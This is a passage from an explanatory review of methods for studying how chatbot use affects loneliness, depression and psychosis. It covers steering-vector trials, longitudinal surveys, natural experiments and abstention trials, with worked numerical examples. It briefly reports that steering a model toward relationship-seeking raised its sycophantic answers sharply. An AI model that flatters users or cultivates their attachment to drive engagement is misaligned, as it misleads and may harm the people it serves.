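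| Reported use | Share truly above 60 minutes | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 10.5% |
| Second group | 20% | 12.0% |
| Third group | 65% | 16.5% |
| Highest group | 90% | 19.0% |

Each risk in the table is an average across people with different risks. In the second group, for example, 80% of people have a risk of 10% and 20% have a risk of 20%, which averages 12%. The four risks therefore seem to rise smoothly. A straight line rising 3 points per group passes within 1 point of all of them. That gap is too small to detect with 1,000 people in each group, because chance alone moves a risk by about 2 points either way. A reader of this table would conclude that cutting down from 40 minutes to 20 reduces the risk, but it has no effect.

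Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022), in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds*, tested how measurement error affects the detection of a threshold in air pollution studies. They simulated 2 million people in 100 cities over 20 years and gave fine particles no effect on deaths below a set level. When the pollution readings were exact, splines clearly showed a threshold of 8.5 micrograms per cubic metre. As the researchers added error, the threshold became harder to see and appeared at a lower concentration, and the estimated effect above it shrank. Some individual curves bent the wrong way. The average over 100 simulated sets of readings still showed a trace of the true shape, but a real study has only one set.

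Toxicologists disagree about how serious this is. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* quotes scientists who hold that smoothing methods can find possible thresholds even with extreme measurement error. The paper objects that error spreads people out along the dose axis and flattens the trend. The simulation supports this objection. Chatbot surveys also have far fewer than 2 million participants, whose answers match recorded use poorly.

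Even with exact logs, a dose-response curve can be hard to interpret because people may have different thresholds. If a quarter of users are harmed above 30 minutes, a quarter above 60, a quarter above 90 and the rest above 120, the average risk rises in even steps, although each person's risk jumps only once. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* notes that for environmental hazards, a population curve that looks straight may reflect a spread of individual thresholds. If thresholds vary in this way, advice to "use it less" might help some people a great deal and others not at all.

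A validation substudy helps with the first problem. In the table above, the observed risk rises by 10 percentage points as the share of people whose true use is above 60 minutes goes from none to all, so researchers who knew those shares could recover the true risks of 10% and 20%. They would also have to try other cut-offs, and with four groups and ordinary sample sizes, several would fit about equally well.

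### Randomising the warmth of a chatbot

If the dose is assigned at random, users' existing distress cannot produce a dose-response gradient. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the dose in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, though their dose was a property of the chatbot. They varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user through humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures.

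The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta has published. As the model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A *steering vector* is a list of the same length that researchers add to those numbers to push the model towards a trait. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and relationship-seeking, the other cold and formal. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. At 0 the model behaved as usual, and at −1 it was at its coldest.

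Written instructions would have given a less reliable dose than steering. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models steered at the extremes of ±1.5 shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5. The unsteered Llama also shifted in a similar way, so people in the zero group could partly set their own dose.

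The team first checked the dose by having 297 people rate and rank conversations at different strengths. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, and coherence showed no significant linear trend. But the vector also raised the model's rate of sycophantic answers on standard tests, from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Because relationship-seeking and sycophancy increased together, we cannot tell from the main results which one people responded to.

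In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Of those who started, 91% finished. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

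People found the moderately warm version, at a strength of 0.5, the most engaging, and attachment to the chatbot also peaked there. Both were lower at full strength. Because the study tested only five strengths, the true peaks could lie on either side of 0.5. On the team's scale, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28.

Grouping doses can hide an effect. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version but was also raised at the coldest extreme. A comparison of all warm versions with all cold ones therefore found no significant difference, although the fitted curve varied with the dose.

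The effects of warmth also changed over time. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because ratings of the warm versions fell and partly because ratings of the cold ones rose. The researchers also measured *separation distress* each week by asking people how far they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, somewhat faster with the warm ones. The evidence for the faster rise is weak (p = 0.045), and most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

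None of this improved people's mental health or social lives. The researchers combined four standard questionnaires into scores for emotional and social health. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent with only a very small effect of warmth, good or bad. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.06), but about the same as people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

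We can learn little from these results about the effect of minutes of use. The "dose" was the strength of the chatbot's behaviour, and everybody in the main trial talked to the chatbot for roughly the same time, 100 to 200 minutes over the month. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night exceeds that total in one evening. No group went without a chatbot, either. The "exposure" in the paper's title is the number of sessions, which is closer to an amount of use, but it had only two levels, one session or a month of them, and people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

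Because the trial fixed the length of every conversation, it also could not detect one way in which warmth might do harm. Outside an experiment, people who find a chatbot more engaging can keep talking to it, so a warmer model may also increase the time they spend with it.

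## Separating the effect of use from the reasons people use chatbots

Outside a trial, people choose when to start and stop using a chatbot, and their reasons may affect their mental health as much as the conversations do. This is called *self-selection*. If a woman uses a companion app because her marriage has ended, the divorce may explain both her use of the app and her low mood. *Reverse causation* is the special case in which the outcome itself causes the use.

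Epidemiologists draw such relationships as arrows from cause to effect. For loneliness, a simple diagram would be:

loneliness in January → chatbot use in February → loneliness in March → chatbot use in April

Loneliness in January may affect chatbot use in February, which is reverse causation. Use in February may affect loneliness in March, which is the effect researchers want to estimate. Lonely people also often stay lonely, and people who chat a lot often keep chatting. A divorce in January could affect both loneliness and use in later months. Repeated surveys can separate some of these influences, but a cross-sectional survey cannot separate any of them.

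### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, in the past four months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey.

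The results depended on the measure of loneliness. When the measure was a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. When it was a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

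Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbots are more likely to change passing feelings of isolation. That is plausible, but a noisy question could produce the same pattern. Suppose chatbots have no effect and 300 of 1,000 people are going through a lonely spell that lasts from one survey to the next. Of these, 40% use chatbots socially, compared with 20% of the others. Each person has an 80% chance of answering the question about isolation accurately in each survey. Among people who answer "not isolated" at the first survey, 31% of chatbot users and 24% of non-users will answer "isolated" at the next, because a larger share of the users were already lonely. A single question is usually noisier than a broad scale, so this bias would be worst for the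 isolation question, where Folk and Dunn found an effect.

Hedrih reports that in Folk and Dunn's study, major life events, including breakups, did not predict more chatbot use four months later. This is some evidence against the idea that events such as divorce lead people to use chatbots more, but people may turn to a chatbot within weeks of a breakup and stop before the next survey. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

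*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and used a *cross-lagged model*, in which each variable at one survey predicts the others at the next. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A stricter version of the model looks only at each person's departures from their usual level, but the researchers' software could not find a solution for it. Lasting differences between students may therefore explain all of these links.

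### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensity of use at the first survey had no direct link to well-being at the second, even when the researchers included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots and counted their later use as zero. Companionship use and self-disclosure had no direct link to later well-being either.

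The team found only indirect links. Intensive users at the first survey tended to still be intensive users at the second, and intensive users at the second had lower well-being than their earlier answers would predict. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association of −0.03. In a second model, intensive users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The indirect association through time spent with others was −0.02.

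The estimates do not support the abstract's claim that lower in-person interaction "mainly" explains the links between chatbot use and well-being. After adjusting for in-person time, the association between later use and well-being was −0.06, about three times as large as the part explained by in-person time. This remaining association was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that does not show that it was zero.

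A larger difficulty is that the same questionnaire measured later use, time with others and later well-being. Someone who became depressed in the spring might stop seeing friends and spend the evenings with Character.AI, and their answers would contribute to the same coefficients. The team also asked about in-person time only at follow-up, so nobody can tell whether intensive users had started seeing people less or had always seen few.

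The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating use at a moment between the surveys, as a weighted average of each person's first and second answers plus random noise. The association between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, and they call the result robust. But averaging two answers adds no information about the months between them. The association also weakened as the average gave more weight to the first answer, the only one collected before the outcome. Either reverse causation or a real effect that fades within weeks would produce that pattern.

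### People who do not come back

Of the 1,182 people in the first Character.AI survey, 743 did not take the second. Nearly all of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit participants, so few refused outright. Still, intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second. Part of this difference arises because more satisfied people were less likely to return, so it doesn't all reflect a decline among users.

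The team used a Heckman selection model, as it had for donated chats. The correction is more credible here because the equation predicting who returned included the number of tasks each person had completed satisfactorily on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning and has no obvious direct effect on well-being.

In Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial of AI use and depression, only 3,109 of 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned after the first survey. Losses on that scale can hide a real effect. Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 other people enter a study, and 20% of the heavy users and 10% of the others become depressed. If 10% of the depressed heavy users return, along with 20% of everyone else, the researchers will see 20 depressed people among 180 heavy users (11%) and 20 among 200 others (10%). The risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.1. Researchers can give extra weight to people who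 resemble those who left, but only on characteristics recorded before people left. They could not do this for the depression that kept heavy users from returning in this example, because it began after the first survey.

### Writing out the target trial

Many errors in studies of this kind come from vague decisions about who is in the study and when the clock starts. The remedy is to write down the *target trial*, the randomised trial that the study should imitate, before analysing any data. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* gives such a protocol for comparing diets among Australians aged 70 and over. Its researchers also planned to repeat the analysis without people who were already depressed or taking antidepressants at the start, which is a check on reverse causation. A protocol for companion chatbots might look like this:

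| Part of the protocol | The trial | An imitation using surveys and usage records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who have never used a companion chatbot and score below 10 on the PHQ-9 | The same |
| Time zero | The day of random assignment | For people who start, the day they start; for the others, a day on which they were eligible and did not start |
| Strategies | At least 30 minutes a day for six months, or no use | The same, checked against the records |
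| Assignment | Chance | Adjustment for the reasons people start and continue |
| Follow-up | 12 months from time zero, including people who quit | The same |
| Contrast | Difference in average PHQ-9 score between the two strategies | The same |

*Time zero* is the moment when a person meets the eligibility rules, enters one of the groups and begins follow-up. Studies go wrong when these three things happen at different times.

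One common mistake is to enrol people who have already used a chatbot for years. Suppose a companion app causes 50 extra cases of depression among every 1,000 people who start using it, all in the first three months, and most of those 50 then quit. A study of people who have used the app for a year and are not depressed will find no extra risk, and researchers might conclude that the app is safe. Comparing *new users* with people who don't start avoids this mistake. Whether established users would benefit from stopping is a separate question, which *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* tested.

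The Character.AI study enrolled only people who had used the service for over a month, and about half had used it for more than a year. The team adjusted for well-being at the first survey, but if the chatbots had already lowered a person's well-being by then, the adjustment removed that harm from the estimate. The emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues has a similar limit, because its frequent users already used AI several times a week at the first survey. Its conclusion that AI is unlikely to worsen depression in most American adults is reasonable for the average established user over a few months. The trial provides much less evidence about new users or small vulnerable groups. If frequent users returned for follow-up at the average rate, fewer than 500 of them were left in the analysis.

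The other common mistake creates *immortal time*, a stretch of follow-up in which people in one group cannot have the outcome because of how the researchers defined the group. Suppose that 1,000 people install an app on January 1. Half stop within days, and the other half would continue all year. The app has no effect, and each half has five severe depressive episodes a month. Anyone who has an episode stops using the app. Researchers then define long-term users as people still using it after six months, and count episodes from January 1.

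The long-term group contains 470 people, because 30 of the 500 who would have continued had an episode and stopped before July. This group has 30 episodes in the year (6.4%), all after June. The short-term group contains the other 530 people and has 90 episodes (17%), so long-term use appears to cut the risk by more than 60%. If the researchers instead start counting on July 1 and leave out everyone who has already had an episode, each group has 30 episodes among 470 people.

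### When use changes the confounder

In the diagram at the start of this section, loneliness in March is harder to handle because it is both a confounder for April's use and a result of February's use. It is a confounder because it affects both later use and later depression. Ignoring it leaves the confounding in place, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes part of the effect of February's use.

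Suppose that half of the 2,000 people in a study use a companion chatbot in the first six months, for reasons unrelated to mood. Early use causes loneliness, so at six months 60% of the users and 40% of the non-users are lonely. In the second half of the year, 80% of the lonely people and 20% of the others use the chatbot. This later use has no effect, and at the end of the year 40% of the people who were lonely at six months are depressed, compared with 10% of the others.

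If everyone used the chatbot all year, 60% would become lonely and 28% would end up depressed (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%). If nobody did, the figure would be 22%. The true effect is therefore 6 percentage points. The study observes these people:

| Use | Lonely at six months | People | Depressed | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | Yes | 480 | 192 | 1.25 | 600 | 240 |
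| Both halves | No | 80 | 8 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| Neither half | Yes | 80 | 32 | 5 | 400 | 160 |
| Neither half | No | 480 | 48 | 1.25 | 600 | 60 |

The other 880 people used a chatbot in only one half of the year. Depression occurred in 200 of the 560 year-round users (36%) and 80 of the 560 never-users (14%), a difference of 21 points. The difference is zero when users and never-users are compared separately among lonely people and among everyone else, because chatbot use caused depression only by making people lonely.

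*Inverse probability weighting* gives the right answer. It weights each person by 1 divided by the probability of their actual use in the second half of the year, given their loneliness at six months. A lonely person who used the chatbot in the second half had an 80% chance of doing so and counts as 1.25 people. A lonely person who stayed away had a 20% chance and counts as five, standing in for the four similar people who used it. In the weighted data, loneliness no longer predicts later use, but the loneliness that early use caused remains. Depression affects 280 of 1,000 weighted year-round users and 220 of 1,000 weighted never-users, a difference of 6 percentage points.

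Ordinary adjustment can also create an association where none exists. Bereavement, for instance, can cause both loneliness and depression. If chatbots also make some people lonely, lonely people who never used one are more likely to have been bereaved than lonely users. Adjusting for loneliness by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users would then make chatbots appear to protect against depression.

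Weighting requires researchers to have accurately recorded everything that affects both later use and later depression. If they measure loneliness poorly, the weights will be poor too. The study also needs enough lonely people who don't use chatbots. If 99% of lonely people used them, each of the remaining 1% would count as 100 people, and a handful of participants could determine the result. Finally, the surveys must be frequent enough to show loneliness changing before use does, and surveys four months apart may not be.

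### Psychotic episodes and other sudden events

Psychotic episodes are rare, so a cohort would need to be huge to contain many. Because an episode can begin within days, researchers can instead study only people who had one, comparing each person's chatbot use shortly before the episode with their use at other times. Genes, childhood and personality cannot confound this comparison because they do not change from one month to the next.

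In a *case-crossover* study, researchers compare a person's exposure shortly before an event with the same person's exposure earlier. Suppose 100 people donate their chat histories after a first episode of psychosis. The researchers check whether each person had a conversation longer than three hours in the week before symptoms began, and whether they had one in a week one month earlier.

| | Long conversation a month earlier | None a month earlier |
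|---|---|---|
| Long conversation in the week before symptoms | 18 | 30 |
| None in the week before symptoms | 12 | 40 |

The 58 people whose exposure was the same in both weeks contribute nothing. The odds ratio is 30 divided by 12, or 2.5.

A *self-controlled case series* uses a person's whole record and compares the rate of events in exposed and unexposed time. Suppose 60 people each had one episode during a 360-day period, and all of them switched on a chatbot's memory at some point in it. If 10 of the episodes fell in the 30 days after switching it on, there were 10 episodes in 1,800 exposed person-days and 50 in 19,800 unexposed person-days, so the rate was 2.2 times as high in the exposed time.

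Both designs need the date of each conversation and the date of the first symptoms, and a survey answer such as "every day" provides neither. Fewer than half of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed gave a date for the harm. Exported chat histories would supply the dates of conversations, but the start of psychosis is often hard to date. People may sleep badly and talk through the night for weeks before anyone notices they are ill. If researchers use the date of hospital admission instead, the week before it will contain many long conversations that the illness caused, and the odds ratio will be large even if chatbots are harmless.

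Factors that change quickly, such as drug use or a breakup, can still confound these studies. Growth in chatbot use can too, because people tend to have used chatbots less in an earlier comparison week, and the problem gets worse the further back that week is. The case series also assumes that an episode does not alter later exposure. It often does, for example when a family takes away the phone, and the method fails entirely for deaths. An update that reaches every user at once, like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, is a poor exposure for the case series because its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that happened in those days.

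### Updates, bans and outages

In a *natural experiment*, something outside people's control changes their exposure. The most useful result so far comes from the companion app Replika. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning them. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts on Replika forums on Reddit from before and after February 3. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by 1 over the same weeks of 2022. There was no such rise after an unrelated update in June 2023.

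The comparisons with 2022 and with the June update make it very likely that the removal caused the anger and sadness on the forums. It is less clear whether the removal made users ill. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a fivefold increase in posts related to mental health, from 0.13% to 0.65%. If those shares refer to the same 12,793 posts, the increase was from about four posts before the change to 63 after. The analysis compares days rather than individuals, and people with nothing to complain about had little reason to post. It also estimates the effect of losing part of a companion, which may not be the opposite of the effect of gaining one.

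In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the effect of starting to use an AI companion. They found 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these people with users of similar earlier behaviour who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. Then they subtracted the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change, a method called *difference-in-differences*. After the first post, Replika users wrote more in ways typical of loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and grief.

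The weak point is time zero, the date when use is assumed to begin. The researchers identified users from forum posts and treated the first post as the start of use, but someone may talk to Replika for a year before joining a forum, and distress may be the reason they join. The posts date from January 2023 to February 2025, a period that includes the removal of erotic role-play, when posting on the forums roughly quadrupled. Anyone who first posted to mourn their companion would count as having just started using it. Dated account records would fix this by showing when each person began.

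Studies of other chatbot changes have provided less evidence. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app at the time. They labelled a version a "shock" if its average rating moved by more than 0.3 stars, about the average change between versions, and found only slightly more anger and sadness in the negative reviews of those versions. They did not follow individual users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined reactions in the first 48 hours after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, too short a period to study depression.

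Researchers have also studied bans and outages, but with outcomes other than health. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT to estimate effects on programmers' output. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) compared share trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The same comparison would work for mood if participants in an experience-sampling study happened to be answering questions during an outage. It could show the effect of a few hours without a chatbot, but not of a year without one.

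Age restrictions may offer a better test. From November 25, 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over it, who should otherwise be similar. If the younger group averaged 20 minutes less use a day and scored 0.2 points lower on the PHQ-9, that would imply that each daily hour of use raises the score by 0.6 points. Some teenagers reportedly still get in, which shrinks the difference in use, and others may move to another app, so researchers would have to measure both groups' use of all chatbots. People also tend to leave school at around 18, which could change their mood on its own, so researchers would need a similar comparison from before the ban.

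China imposed broader restrictions in July 2026, when a national policy took effect that bans AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". Some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). A cohort study that had surveyed Chinese users before July could measure how long that feeling lasts and whether people see more of their friends.

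## Randomised trials: assigned use and actual use

In a randomised trial, researchers change people's chatbot use deliberately, rather than relying on bans or outages, and choose at random whose use to change. Random assignment makes the assigned groups comparable, but it does not make heavy and light users comparable, because participants chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot.

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a chatbot and asks another 1,000 to go without. The chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and 400 people in each group are lonely at the end. In the chatbot group, 200 of the 400 lonely people and 120 of the other 600 become heavy users. Comparing the groups as assigned correctly shows no effect, since 40% of each group is lonely. But within the chatbot group, 62.5% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 29% of the rest.

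The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference in outcomes between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people followed their instructions. It therefore usually understates the effect on people who do follow them. *Contamination*, when people in the comparison group get the treatment anyway, shrinks it further. If chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations, and 70% of the chatbot group and 30% of the comparison group use a chatbot, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 0.08. Contamination is hard to prevent in chatbot trials because anyone with a phone can open ChatGPT.

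### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang of MIT and her colleagues, working with OpenAI, published the trial that accompanied the platform analysis by Phang and colleagues. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Each participant got a new ChatGPT account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who finished were paid $100.

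Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three versions of ChatGPT and three kinds of task. One version spoke in an engaging manner, another spoke in a more distant, professional manner, and the third used only text. Some participants got a personal prompt each day, such as asking for help to reflect on a treasured memory. Others got a practical prompt, such as asking how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything.

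The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and people might have changed in the same way over those four weeks without it.

With time spent held constant, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use, than people in the text group. These advantages shrank among people who talked for longer, especially with the neutral voice. People given personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people given open-ended ones. Comparing two voice groups with text and two kinds of task with open-ended chat, on four outcomes, gives 16 tests, not counting any that involve time spent.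 If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, so a small isolated difference deserves little weight.

The groups also differed less in their actual use of ChatGPT than in their assigned use. People in the voice groups could still type, and nearly 70% of all participants had never used voice mode before the study. Automatic classifiers found more signs of emotional engagement in the engaging voice's replies than in the neutral voice's, but the most in text replies.

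Only 39% of the recruits finished. Each of the nine groups ended with at least 99 people, but similar group sizes don't show that similar people stayed in each group. The results apply to people who would use a chatbot every day for a month.

### Minutes that nobody assigned

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and reported more dependence and more problematic use. Among the heaviest users, the changes in socialising, dependence and problematic use were statistically significant.

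This result is observational although it comes from a trial. The trial randomly assigned participants a voice or text chatbot, but they chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, so most people did little more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Those who went well beyond the minimum chose to, and lonely people had more reason to do so. Fang was wary of a causal reading, pointing out that the study did not control how much time people spent and had no group without a chatbot, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. Jason Phang of OpenAI told Platformer (*How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*) that the findings were "correlations from a preliminary study".

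The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much but not all of this problem. Suppose chatbots have no effect, loneliness stays the same all month, and time spent has a correlation of 0.3 with true loneliness. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the adjusted analysis will still show about 0.06 standard deviations more loneliness for each extra standard deviation of time. Loneliness can also change during the month and lead people to talk to ChatGPT more.

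The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, and used those scores as the baseline. Adjusting for them removes any effect that ChatGPT had during that week.

Adjusting for time spent chatting can also bias the comparison between randomised groups. Suppose a voice chatbot gets people to talk for longer but has no effect on loneliness, and 40 of 100 people in each group are lonely.

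| | Talked for long | Of these, lonely | Talked briefly | Of these, lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text group | 26 | 20 (77%) | 74 | 20 (27%) |
| Voice group | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |

In this example, voice users look less lonely at either length of use, although the two groups are equally lonely overall. This is because the voice drew many contented people into long conversations, which lowered the average loneliness of long users. In the actual trial, the heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group with the engaging voice and no set task, so the version of the chatbot may well have affected how long people used it. The bias is probably small, since most people talked for about five minutes whichever version they got, but the advantages of voice were small too. Leaving time out of the model would be safer.

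### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can create a group without a chatbot by recruiting people who already use one and taking it away from some of them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports such a trial, which a Stanford team ran between May and July 2026 with 625 ChatGPT users. A computer sorted them into blocks by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, so that both groups would contain similar users, then assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the addresses of 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers every device on the account, so a message sent from a phone would show up.

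Most participants (84.7%) named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. After two weeks, the abstainers were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group (p = 0.03). They had also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general well-being did not differ significantly between the groups at either point.

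A p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01, so the benefit could be close to zero. Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, so a single result at this level is modest evidence. The result is more convincing because the gap persisted at follow-up, although many of the same people answered both times.

People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, but people who reported more minutes a day did not. Tenure may matter more because effects build up. It may also only appear to matter more, because an account's age is easy to establish, while errors in reported minutes could hide a real difference between heavy and light users. Randomisation makes abstainers and controls comparable within each tenure group, but tenure itself was not randomised, so long-standing users may benefit more because they differ from newer ones in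 age or occupation.

### Unequal losses

More people left the control group than the abstention group.

| | 14 days without AI | One day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the final survey | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Of these, complied fully | 214 (81.4%) | 217 (91.6%) |
| Payment for abstaining | $80 | $5.71 |

The payments probably explain much of this unequal loss of participants, which epidemiologists call *differential attrition*. Someone who stands to earn $80 has more reason to stay to the end than someone who has finished a single day for $5.71.

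Attrition could bias the result if the people who left the control group differed from those who stayed. For example, the controls with the fullest social lives may have been the least willing to answer more surveys. If the control group had kept as many people as the abstention group, the extra people would have made up about 14% of its finishers. They would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the rest to eliminate the difference of 0.10. That is a large gap, so attrition is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But a gap of less than 0.1 would be enough to make the result statistically non-significant.

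The Stanford team handled missing answers with a statistical model that uses everything each person reported before leaving the study. The model assumes that people with the same earlier answers would have had similar outcomes whether or not they left. A second analysis, which gave extra weight to people who finished but resembled those who left, produced similar estimates.

### The effect among compliers

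The 0.10 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who did not give up AI. To estimate the effect on those who did, researchers calculate the *complier average causal effect*, also called the local average treatment effect:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference between the groups in the share who took the treatment.

If 81% of the abstention group went without AI for two weeks and nobody in the control group did, the calculation gives −0.10 / 0.81, or −0.12. It leaves out the control group's 92% because that is the share who managed one day without it. Dividing by 0.81 also widens the confidence interval by the same factor, to about −0.23 to −0.01, so it adds no evidence that an effect exists.

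The 81% is a crude figure because one message was enough to make a person non-compliant. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe on the thirteenth day counts the same as someone who never stopped using it. The formula credits neither with any benefit from abstaining, though the first person had nearly the full treatment. If the benefit is proportional to the days without AI, the estimate depends on what the non-compliers did:

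| Assumption | Average share of the abstention completed | Effect of full abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliers abstained on 13 of the 14 days | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| Non-compliers abstained on half the days | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Non-compliers never abstained | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| Neither non-compliers nor people who left the trial ever abstained | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| Hidden use brought the true share down to 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.17 |

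Participants may have hidden some of their AI use. The extension blocked AI sites in Chrome and could detect ChatGPT activity on any device, but it could not detect Gemini on a phone, a second ChatGPT account or an assistant built into a word processor. The researchers relied on participants to admit to those uses, and participants could lose $80 by doing so.

The formula also assumes that the assignment affected loneliness only by stopping people from using AI. The abstainers knew what they were giving up and may have guessed that the researchers expected them to see more of their friends. They also stood to earn about $74 more than the controls. Either the guess or the money could have lowered their loneliness scores a little, even if abstaining did not, and dividing by 0.81 would enlarge that error along with the effect.

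The Stanford team put its own complier analyses in the paper's supplement and listed them among its departures from the pre-registered plan. Analysing each participant's data is better than dividing one published number by another because it can adjust for starting loneliness and tenure. The analysis would still depend on the one-message rule if it used the same definition of compliance. The extension recorded the date of each person's first violation, which would allow a finer measure.

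Trials that encourage chatbot use also need to measure how much the assignment changes actual use. The registry entry for *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* calls this effect the "first stage" and measures it by the number of days on which people chat with an AI about personal matters. Without that measurement, a finding of no effect on loneliness could mean either that chatbot use doesn't affect loneliness or that hardly anyone changed their habits.

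### Reported and recorded use after the trial

Two weeks after the abstention ended, former abstainers reported spending less time on AI than controls did (coefficient −0.43, p < 0.001). The ChatGPT records showed no significant difference in time between the groups (−0.11, p = 0.80). Someone reading only the survey would conclude that two weeks off had reduced people's later AI use.

Part of the explanation is that only 172 of the abstainers shared their usage data, while about 440 people from the two groups answered the follow-up survey. For time, the p-value of 0.80 implies a confidence interval from about −1.0 to 0.8. That range includes the survey estimate of −0.43, so the records are consistent with the survey. The records are more informative about the number of sessions, where the coefficient was −0.04 and the implied interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.15. The researchers analysed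 recorded use on a logarithmic scale, so its coefficients may not be directly comparable with the −0.43, but a large, lasting drop in ChatGPT use should have reduced the number of sessions.

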